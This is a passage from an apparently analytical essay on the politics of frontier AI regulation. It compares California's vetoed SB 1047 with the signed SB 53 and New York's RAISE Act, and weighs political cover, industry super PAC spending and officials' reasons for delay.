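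Schumer's 56 senators will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Raw Story named four Republican senators who took the danger seriously in September. One of them, Tillis, will have retired, which leaves Cramer, Hawley and Kennedy. Thune could be the fourth if the Democrats accept light-touch regulation.

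## California and New York: from a veto to signed laws

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models, but the legislatures of California and New York have sent bills on them to their governors. California did so twice. Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed Senate Bill 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed Senate Bill 53 exactly a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced both bills, and both dealt with catastrophic risk. These two decisions come closer to a controlled comparison than any other pair on AI, though much else changed in the year between them.

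### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to adopt a written safety plan, publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut the model down completely. The plan had to show how the developer would take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

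The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would have had to get an outside audit every year from 2026, submit a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. If a violation caused injury or damage, or threatened public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation, in addition to any damages.

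The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024. In August the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted it 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Fifteen Assembly members did not vote. A bill needs a majority of all 80 seats to pass the Assembly, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no but gives opponents less to quote. Some of the 15 may have been absent.

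Wiener softened the bill over the summer, but the number of senators voting no rose from one to nine. The text alone can't explain that increase. Companies, investors and members of Congress had campaigned against the bill during that time.

### Supporters, opponents and a guarded letter

SB 1047's sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and two advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Their early allies, listed in a committee analysis on CalMatters' *SB 1047* page, were mostly AI safety organizations and small technology firms, along with a council of iron workers. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Elon Musk also supported it, but he had endorsed Donald Trump that July and was moving company headquarters to Texas, so his support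 offered little political cover to a Democratic governor of California.

ThePrint reported that Google and Meta raised concerns with Wiener, and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. A coalition letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), argued that the bill should have regulated the misuse of models, not their development. Mozilla, which favors AI regulation in general, worried that developers who release models for anyone to modify could test a model properly and still be liable after a stranger altered it.

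The opposition most likely to matter to Newsom came from his own party. On August 15, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked him to veto the bill if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes their complaint that it was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" while neglecting deepfakes and disinformation. They also feared for the state's economy. One of them, Ro Khanna, was criticizing AI executives by October 2026. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico had suggested that she opposed Wiener's bill because he might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat, but she denied this on KQED,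 a San Francisco public radio station.

So many prominent Democrats opposed the bill that a veto could hardly look like a betrayal of the party. Newsom also had political cover, because if a disaster followed, he could cite the opposition of the senior Democrat on the House science committee.

Anthropic might have given Newsom cover to sign the bill, though opponents could also have quoted the reservations in its letter to him. In that letter, sent on August 21, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was "not certain of this". The company expected that AI could enable serious misuse in as little as one to three years, and thought firms like itself could manage the bill's burden. It still had concerns, including the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and it blamed the bill's backers for realizing too late how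 much opposition burdensome rules would attract.

Wiener had made large concessions for this lukewarm support. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that he dropped a planned new agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a model caused damage, both at Anthropic's suggestion. He also removed perjury charges for developers who wrongly certified a model as safe.

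### The reasons Newsom gave for his veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He wanted safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". He had therefore publicly acknowledged the danger while rejecting a particular remedy.

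Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people a false sense of security. It would also apply strict standards to a large model doing the most basic jobs. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading, and mentioned that the federal AI Safety Institute was already working on guidance.

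Some of this resembles the House Democrats' letter, which also called the field immature and asked for attention to demonstrable risks. But if the letter gave Newsom political cover, he used only part of its argument. He had written that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", whereas House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) repeats Lofgren's view that the federal government should handle the issue.

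In the message, Newsom also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. If one of them had left after he signed the bill, voters could have traced the lost jobs to him. If a model caused a disaster years after the veto, they would have more trouble tracing it to him, since Congress, the company and whoever misused the model would share the blame. Arnold's account of traceability predicts this asymmetry. It doesn't prove that Newsom's stated objections were insincere, because a governor may also want to keep the industry for the sake of the state.

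### The expert group and its report

Along with the veto, Newsom announced that AI experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails". One of them was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Li had argued against SB 1047 in an op-ed. She led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

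In its June 2025 report, the group called on lawmakers to require transparency from AI developers and protect whistleblowers, and said California had a responsibility to make generative AI safe, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January as a narrower bill, and he added transparency requirements to the bill after the report came out.

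It is unclear whether Newsom wanted advice or only political cover, because nobody outside his office knows whether he would have suppressed an unwelcome answer. By appointing Li, a well-known critic of SB 1047, he made it unlikely that the group would recommend the same bill again, but the group could still have advised against any new law. Its recommendation to pass one was more persuasive than the same advice from Hinton, who had wanted the stronger bill. Li's role also made it harder for opponents to dismiss the report as the work of alarmists.

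### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety practices. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047 and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The law protects employees who report serious risks and sets up a consortium to create a public computing cluster for research. The state's technology department must recommend updates every year, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025).

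The law doesn't ban releasing a dangerous model or require a shutdown switch or an audit. The attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation. That is a hundredth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation that did harm, for the $1 billion model in the earlier example.

FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* records 59 Assembly votes for SB 53, 11 more than the 48 for SB 1047. Overriding a veto takes 54 Assembly votes and two-thirds of the Senate, so SB 53 had enough support in the Assembly and SB 1047 did not. But the California Legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years, so Newsom had little reason to fear an override.

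Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime. Trade groups still objected. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking the state to accept compliance with federal or European frameworks in place of separate California rules.

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) credited the experts' report with providing "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". He noted that the country had no comprehensive federal policy and encouraged the Legislature to align the law with any federal standards adopted later, while keeping SB 53's high bar. The law already lets developers meet its incident-reporting rules through a federal route. Newsom did not mention Anthropic or any other company, so if he was using political cover in the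 message, it came from the experts' report.

| What changed | SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | SB 53, signed September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements | Hinton, Bengio and Musk; guarded approval from Anthropic | Full endorsement from Anthropic |
| Expert report | None | Report by Newsom's own group, recommending transparency and whistleblower protection |
| Company opposition | Google, Meta, OpenAI, investors and trade groups | Trade groups; OpenAI asked for deference to other frameworks |
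| Strength of the bill | Reasonable care, shutdown, yearly audits, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Published safety practices, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| Largest civil penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Federal politics | Biden's executive order in force; California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill | Biden's order revoked; the Trump administration wanted to pause state AI laws |

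### What a company's endorsement is worth to a governor

A California governor who regulates AI is most vulnerable to the charge of driving away employers. A large AI company based in San Francisco can weaken that charge by saying it can operate under the law, whereas a Nobel laureate or a former general can do little about it. Anthropic's support was also surprising, because companies rarely ask for new duties and penalties. It probably made an attack on Newsom less likely to succeed and less damaging.

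However, which bills a company endorses depends on how much they would burden it. Anthropic's 2024 letter had named three essentials of good regulation: transparency about safety practices, a harder incentive to make those practices work (such as liability for catastrophes), and no needless burdens. Without the second, Anthropic argued, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though it does well only on the first and third. It does much less about the second, since a developer largely writes its own plan and the penalties are small for a company of Anthropic's size.

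The change is defensible, since Anthropic may have decided that a modest law was better than none, especially with the White House opposed to state regulation. But in that case, the endorsement is evidence that the bill is affordable, and only weak evidence of whether it is enough to prevent a catastrophe. Ted Cruz's suspicion of "rent-seeking" also applies, although SB 53's revenue threshold exempts most smaller rivals from its heaviest duties. A governor who waits for political cover from companies will tend to get it for the laws they object to least.

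### Cover or a weaker bill

The argument that political cover mattered starts with Newsom's veto and signing messages. In 2024 he said he wanted better evidence, then he appointed people to gather it, and in 2025 he cited their report when he signed. Opposition in the state Senate also grew during the summer of 2024 while the bill got weaker, which suggests that politicians were responding to more than its text.

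SB 53 required so much less of companies than the bill Newsom had vetoed that he may have needed no political cover to sign it. In 2024 he approved 17 other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and labeling, without waiting for his experts. Those narrower laws dealt with harms voters already recognized, so they aren't a perfect parallel, but they show he was willing to regulate the industry when the political risk was low. KQED's headline about a bill "tailored to meet tech industry tastes" reflects the same view.

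SB 53 did not fix the flaw Newsom had complained about. He had objected to rules that applied only to the most expensive, large-scale models, but SB 53 kept the computing threshold and placed most of its duties on the richest developers. A small, specialized and dangerous model from a start-up could fall outside both bills. Newsom might reply that a crude threshold matters less when a law mostly requires disclosure. That is a fair point about the burden on large models, but a law that misses small models can still give a false sense of security. So his main stated objection can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other unless the strength of the bill also mattered.

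The two explanations are hard to separate because the political cover was made to fit the weaker bill. A report by Newsom's experts recommended transparency, Wiener wrote a transparency bill, and Anthropic endorsed it. The report would have been poor cover for SB 1047, which went well beyond its recommendations.

Signing may also have required both political cover and a weaker bill. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that signing the strong bill is worth 4 units to a governor and signing the weak one is worth 3. A successful attack would do 20 units of harm after the strong bill but only 10 after the weak one, because the weak bill gives companies less reason to leave. The chance of such an attack is 0.4 without cover and 0.25 with it.

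| | Without cover | With cover |
|---|---|---|
| Strong bill | 4 − 8 = −4 (veto) | 4 − 5 = −1 (veto) |
| Weak bill | 3 − 4 = −1 (veto) | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 (sign) |

In this example, the governor vetoes the weak bill without cover and the strong bill even with it, so the signature requires both the weaker bill and the cover. California provides evidence for only the top left and bottom right cells, and other numbers would fit those equally well. For example, if the chance of attack were 0.28 instead of 0.4, the governor would still veto the strong bill but would sign the weak one even without cover.

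Federal politics also complicates the comparison. In 2024 Newsom could point to a Democratic administration already working on the problem, and Democrats in Congress were asking him to leave it to them. By September 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's order, and Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) noted that the administration and key Republicans wanted a pause on state AI laws. Deferring to Washington now meant deferring to Trump, which would have been an awkward excuse for a Democrat with national ambitions. California politicians had also begun defending their right to legislate. In May 2025 more than 30 state legislators from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the proposed moratorium (California State Assembly, *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025)). That November Doris Matsui, a California House Democrat who had not signed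 the 2024 letter, cited Newsom's signing message in her own letter against overriding state laws (Office of Rep. Matsui (2025)).

SB 53's weaker terms probably influenced Newsom's decision to sign more than political cover did. He had already agreed in 2024 that the danger called for state action, and the two bills differed most in how much they could cost a company. But he might well have hesitated to sign even SB 53 if Li's group had advised against it and every large developer had opposed it.

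Records from the governor's office could show more clearly than his public messages whether the bill's strength or the lack of political cover mattered more. If his staff told Wiener in 2024 that they would accept a disclosure law at once, the bill's strength was the obstacle. If they told him that no bill could proceed until experts had reported, cover mattered more. Researchers could also compare Assembly votes on the two bills and ask members who abstained on SB 1047 but voted for SB 53 which change made the difference, although those members would have reason to credit the experts. The best evidence would come from governors who faced combinations missing from these cases, such as a strong bill backed by both an expert report and companies.

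### New York follows with the RAISE Act

New York comes close to one of those combinations. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the legislators had no California law to point to. An industry-funded political group has since spent money to defeat Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, did not sign it until December, after SB 53 had become law.

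The June version had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train. Hochul's changes cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. After New York's legislature passed penalties like those in the bill Newsom vetoed, Hochul would in effect accept only something close to the bill he signed.

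Hochul signed the June text on condition that legislators amend it in the new year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her approval memo, in which she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They give a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York also went further than California on incident response, disclosure of ownership and penalties.

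California's law seems to have given Hochul some political cover. When she signed New York's, she described it as building on California's framework and creating a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. Days earlier, on December 11, Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws, complaining of 50 "discordant" sets of state rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Matching California also helped Hochul answer that complaint, because the two states' rules were nearly the same.

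But a simpler explanation for the matching text is that Hochul may have wanted a law that companies would have less reason to fight, whoever had written it first. A company that already complies with SB 53 can meet most of New York's requirements at little extra cost. The delay is also weak evidence that she was waiting for Newsom, since New York governors often leave contested bills until the end of the year.

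Either way, California's example did not persuade Hochul to accept the stronger version. This supports the view that a bill's strength matters more than cover, though California's law gives another governor cover only for rules about as strict as its own. A governor who goes much further has to defend the difference alone. An early, modest law could therefore make the next modest law easier to sign and a strict one harder. Hochul's additions show that a governor can still go somewhat beyond California's rules.

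### How the two laws stand in late 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so nobody has yet felt the burden of the law Hochul signed. Curl and Rozenshtein wrote in *Mapping AI Policy* (March 2026) that the two laws were becoming a de facto national standard for catastrophic AI risk. A third governor who signs a similar bill could now point to two large states with such laws and to companies that already comply with California's rules.

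Both laws are still vulnerable to federal action. The stalled Senate draft and the FRONTIER Act would each override or suspend state laws like these, though neither had passed by early December. Newsom's signing message leaves him room to accept a federal replacement if it protects Californians at least as well as SB 53 does.

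## Cover for delay and for opposing regulation

Political cover can protect officials who refuse to act as well as those who act, as Gavin Newsom's veto and later signature in California suggest. Officials usually need less cover to do nothing, because inaction is harder for voters to trace.

### Forums, task forces and select committees

An official who asks for more study can admit that AI is a serious problem without choosing a remedy that somebody will attack. Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer held nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators. At the first, he asked a room of technology executives, labor leaders and researchers whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. The roadmap that he and three other senators published in May 2024 called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research but left most of the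 rules for committees to consider.

The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) praised the four senators behind the roadmap for learning quickly but warned that deferring to committees could delay legislation until it was too late. It also warned that the November election might disrupt the work, and Republicans then won the Senate, which cost Schumer control of its agenda. The institute acknowledged that senators often defer to committees. But these four had formed their group partly because AI did not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction, so the roadmap sent AI back to the committee system they had been trying to get around.

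The House set up an AI task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats in February 2024. It published 89 recommendations on December 17, 17 days before that Congress ended, so any bill based on them would have to wait for the next Congress. For most of 2024, House members could tell voters who asked about AI that a task force was looking into it. But for its two chairs, the study seems to have been preparation for legislating, since Jay Obernolte later sponsored the FRONTIER Act and Ted Lieu sponsored the "kill switch" bill.

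Proposals for more study continued in 2026. In March, Mike Rounds, one of the roadmap's four authors, and Mark Warner planned a bill for a commission to examine federal AI policy (Rundle 2026, *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban*). Ruben Gallego wrote a letter asking for a Senate select committee to study civil rights, elections, critical infrastructure, AI's energy use, and how to set safeguards while keeping America in the lead (Office of Senator Gallego). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also called for a select committee, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* on September 29, the same day Ted Cruz blocked Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board.

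A new committee could also speed up legislation. In November, a senator proposed a select committee on AI while Senate Democrats were looking for a way to set guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a committee of both chambers to deal with AI that automates AI research, which it describes as an urgent threat. If several committees each control part of the subject, one committee with authority over all of it might finish a bill sooner. But most select committees can only investigate and recommend, so a senator who wants a law should ask for a committee that can write one and has a deadline.

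### When a president acts first

A legislature can also leave a problem to the executive. In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (2026), Laura MacCleery, a policy director at the civil rights organization UnidosUS, argues that President Biden's executive action used up time and political capital that could have gone into legislation, and that it gave Congress "cover to do nothing but write bland reports".

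Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 removed that cover, yet Congress passed no law on frontier models in the next 22 months. This suggests the order was not the main obstacle, though the 2024 election also gave Republicans control of Congress, and many of them wanted less regulation. MacCleery herself says Biden acted alone because Congress was gridlocked. If so, Congress was already failing to act before the order, which may have made inaction only slightly more comfortable.

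Newsom's veto message is better evidence that officials use executive action as cover, because he mentioned the federal AI Safety Institute's work while rejecting a bill. British ministers have done something similar. Rishi Sunak announced his AI safety institute while declining to rush into regulation. Labour, which replaced his government, promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules on the most powerful models, and ControlAI was still asking the government to deliver them in the spring of 2026. An institute that tests models gives ministers a good answer when asked what they are doing, but it can also produce the evidence a later law would need.

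### The race with China

At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Cruz said the United States would beat China by out-innovating it, not by imposing European-style rules on developers. That November, Trump posted that China would easily catch up unless a single federal standard replaced the states' AI rules. Vice President Vance also cited China to explain his doubts about a pause. The industry uses the argument too. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) describes a new political group that defended AI's growth as critical to countering China.

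MacCleery calls competition with China a "perpetual excuse" that politicians use even against privacy rules and basic accountability checks. But an official can sincerely believe that competition is a reason not to regulate. If superintelligence is possible and America slows down alone, a Chinese laboratory might build it first and be no more careful. Even someone terrified of AI could therefore oppose an American pause.

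The argument that regulation would help China catch up with America is much stronger against some rules than others. A licensing requirement that delays every new model by several months could reduce America's lead, but protecting employees who report dangers would hardly slow development. Officials who cite China against every proposed rule are probably not weighing that risk each time.

Rivalry with China can also justify restrictions. In November 2025, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a resolution backing limits on China's access to advanced chips. Coons said the country could not let China "leap ahead of us" (Office of Senator Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). American chipmakers lose sales under such limits, so politicians who support the limits are accepting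 some cost to American business in order to compete with China.

### Waiting for one national rule

Some officials oppose a state AI law on the grounds that Washington should set the rules. The argument has merit, since companies sell the same model in every state, and California's legislators answer only to Californians even when their law changes what people in Ohio can use. But as long as Congress passes nothing, the argument also lets an official favor regulation in general while opposing every actual bill.

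After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against overriding state AI laws, Republican leaders tried that autumn to override them through the annual defense bill, but gave up in December. Bipartisan opposition had defeated the idea twice in one year, according to NOTUS. Trump then issued his order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation. MacCleery reports that the framework would override state laws, create no new regulator and shield developers from liability. She compares this to the tobacco and gun lobbies' strategy of complaining about a patchwork of state laws and then making sure the federal replacement does little.

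History gives some support to her suspicion. During the fight over the 2025 moratorium, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that when Congress had overridden state rules before, it had put federal rules in their place, which the moratorium would not have done. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would pair its pause on state laws with new federal duties for large developers, so its supporters can more plausibly say they want a national rule.

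Some opponents of the moratorium evidently did not object to federal rules. Marsha Blackburn, who had led the amendment to remove the moratorium, was circulating a draft AI bill of nearly 300 pages by March 2026.

### Industry money and the race for Alex Bores's seat

An official who speaks about AI risk or sponsors a bill on it may face millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Much of this money comes from super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

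The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

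Leading the Future borrowed its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), crypto companies raised a huge campaign fund in 2024 and used it to punish candidates who opposed the regulation they preferred and to reward allies in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year, the main crypto super PAC quickly took credit.

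Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores warned that the group's spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). The group said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead.

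Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's count. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total from all groups supporting him at $19 million. Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, on June 23, 2026. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39 percent and Bores had 35, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

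Bores's defeat was not a clear win for the industry. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech, he told both companies that he would not take his "cues from either of you". He had been the favorite, and Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, had given $10 million to help him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had polled in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Calvin was on Bores's side, but the close result makes it hard to argue that the industry's money devastated Bores's campaign.

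Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant as a signal to other politicians. At $8 million a race, Leading the Future's first $100 million would have paid for only about a dozen similar campaigns, so the threat works only if many more politicians than that fear being next. The group also went after the law's lead sponsor and left the co-sponsor alone. If cautious legislators noticed, it would be harder to find someone to introduce the next bill, even if plenty of members were willing to co-sponsor it.

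Public First tries to reduce that fear. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helps lead it, told NOTUS he wanted candidates to know they can discuss AI without fearing that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep." In the worked example, this would lower the chance that an attack succeeds. But it can also expose a candidate to accusations of working for Anthropic, and Lasher used his speech to dismiss both companies.

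Other officials had reason to think they could survive such pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He campaigned against technology money and won his state Senate race on the same day Bores lost. In September, Bores himself said the range of acceptable positions was wide open (Gioino, 2026, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*). Dozens of members of Congress had just called for action on AI, so Bores's defeat had evidently not deterred them.

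The November elections probably weakened the threat further. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

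The groups could still advertise a good record. By the later primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won and only one had lost, according to an article posted by the Office of Representative Lieu. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that such records can mean little, since the main crypto network won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The network also spent heavily to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White thinks much of these groups' influence in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance. If so, members will have less reason to keep quiet in 2027.

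But successful deterrence is hard to see because its main result is a bill that nobody introduces. It may also work better in state legislatures, where campaigns cost far less. Jenkins (2025), in *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*, counted three new super PACs that September, two of them funded by Meta, and expected much of their money to go toward state races and policy fights. Researchers could look for deterrence by comparing the number of AI bills introduced in states these groups targeted with the number in states they ignored.

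### Whom British ministers meet

British law limits campaign spending, so companies there have more reason to seek influence through meetings. Using official disclosures, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministers' meetings about AI from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, about five a week. In that department's meetings, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind appeared 37 times, more than everyone outside the industry combined (28).

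A minister who hears mostly from companies will easily find reasons to delay a law and respected people to quote in support. But the count doesn't include what attendees said. The department's job includes attracting investment, and some of the companies it meets have warned of catastrophe. The figures also leave out informal contacts and meetings with ministers' political advisers and with ordinary MPs, whom ControlAI mainly targets. lgonza and the co-author, who have ties to ControlAI, acknowledge that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and does not prove undue influence.

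A comparison with other policy areas would help interpret this ratio. If health ministers also meet drug companies nine times as often as patients' groups, the AI ratio may be typical of British government. It could still be harmful, but it would be poor evidence that AI companies have unusual access.

### Telling a reason from a pretext

An official who asks for more study, worries about China or wants a single national rule may be sincere. The best test is what the official does when the stated obstacle disappears.

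| Stated reason | What would remove it | What officials have done so far |
|---|---|---|
| The subject needs more study | A finished report | Obernolte and Lieu sponsored bills after the task force reported |
| The president is already acting | The end of his policy | Congress passed no law on frontier models after Trump revoked Biden's order |
| Rules would help China | Rules that barely slow American companies, or that China accepts too | Cruz negotiated over a duty of care but blocked Warner's safety board |
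| The rules should be national | A federal bill with real duties | Obernolte sponsored one; the Senate talks stalled |

Most bills fail, so a failed bill is weak evidence that any one member wanted delay. Whether the member sponsored or supported a bill is a fairer test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the officials who ask for a study want guidance and half want delay. After the report appears, 60 percent of the first group support a bill, but only 10 percent of the second do. If an official supports no bill, the chance that they wanted delay rises from 50 percent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69 percent. If the official again supports no bill after a second study, and the two decisions are independent, it rises to about 84 percent. One unused report should therefore count for much less than a series of them.

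Warner passes this test easily because, six months after proposing a commission, he asked the Senate to create a board with enforceable standards, without waiting for the commission to report.

Cruz's motives are harder to judge. He tried to stop states from regulating AI, cited China as a reason to reject European-style rules, and blocked Warner's bill, calling it hasty. But he spent September 2026 negotiating a federal bill with a duty of care. That record fits someone who sincerely wants light national rules at least as well as it fits someone looking for excuses not to regulate. His vote on a bill he had helped write would be better evidence of his motives than anything he has said about China.

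Officials can be more credible if they say in advance what would change their minds. A senator could promise to support licensing if a federal test found that a model could help build a biological weapon, or to accept California's rules if Congress passed nothing by a certain date. Politicians seldom make such promises, probably because voters could then hold them to their word.

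## Whether officials and advocates should wait for cover

An official who fears superintelligence has to decide when to say so. A lone warning may achieve nothing and make the next one harder, but if the official waits for an alarming event or for support from colleagues and endorsers, it may come too late to help. Advocates face a similar choice about how bluntly to speak, though they don't risk losing a seat.

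### The case for waiting

People who favor waiting argue that an early, isolated stand fails, that the failure makes the position look like a losing one, and that the same stand would have succeeded later with political cover.

Politicians who took early stands on AI have mostly failed to pass their bills, but they have fared better themselves. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sat in committee for a year. Yet Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won the congressional seat held by Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed the bill. He led by 55.5 percent to 44.5 when his opponent conceded (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*). Writing AI bills did not end his career, but his win is weak evidence that voters liked them, because San Franciscans had many reasons to vote for him.

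Early stands can also attract allies. Zhou (2026) reported in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* that Public First Action, part of the network that had supported Alex Bores, put another $3 million behind Wiener. The attacks on Bores also drew new donors. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million to help him, according to Brown and colleagues. But Bores's race became the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner, and donors are unlikely to spend that much in dozens of districts.

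The evidence that failure taints a position is mixed. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, and New York then enacted its own law, so the veto did not stop states from legislating on the subject. But neither state has enacted anything as strict as SB 1047, and the veto may have made the strict version look unwinnable. Axios did not read Bores's defeat as a sign that future candidates would "cower" from pro-safety positions. However, successful deterrence is hard to see, so failure could taint a position more than the evidence suggests.

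The claim that taking a stand later would have succeeded has the least support. In September 2026, members of Congress had more cover on AI than ever before, and they still passed no binding rules. Cover did come before success in California, but the bill was much weaker by then. A better reason to wait is that legislators may learn which remedy works before they pass a law, which matters because they seldom move quickly to amend one they have just fought over.

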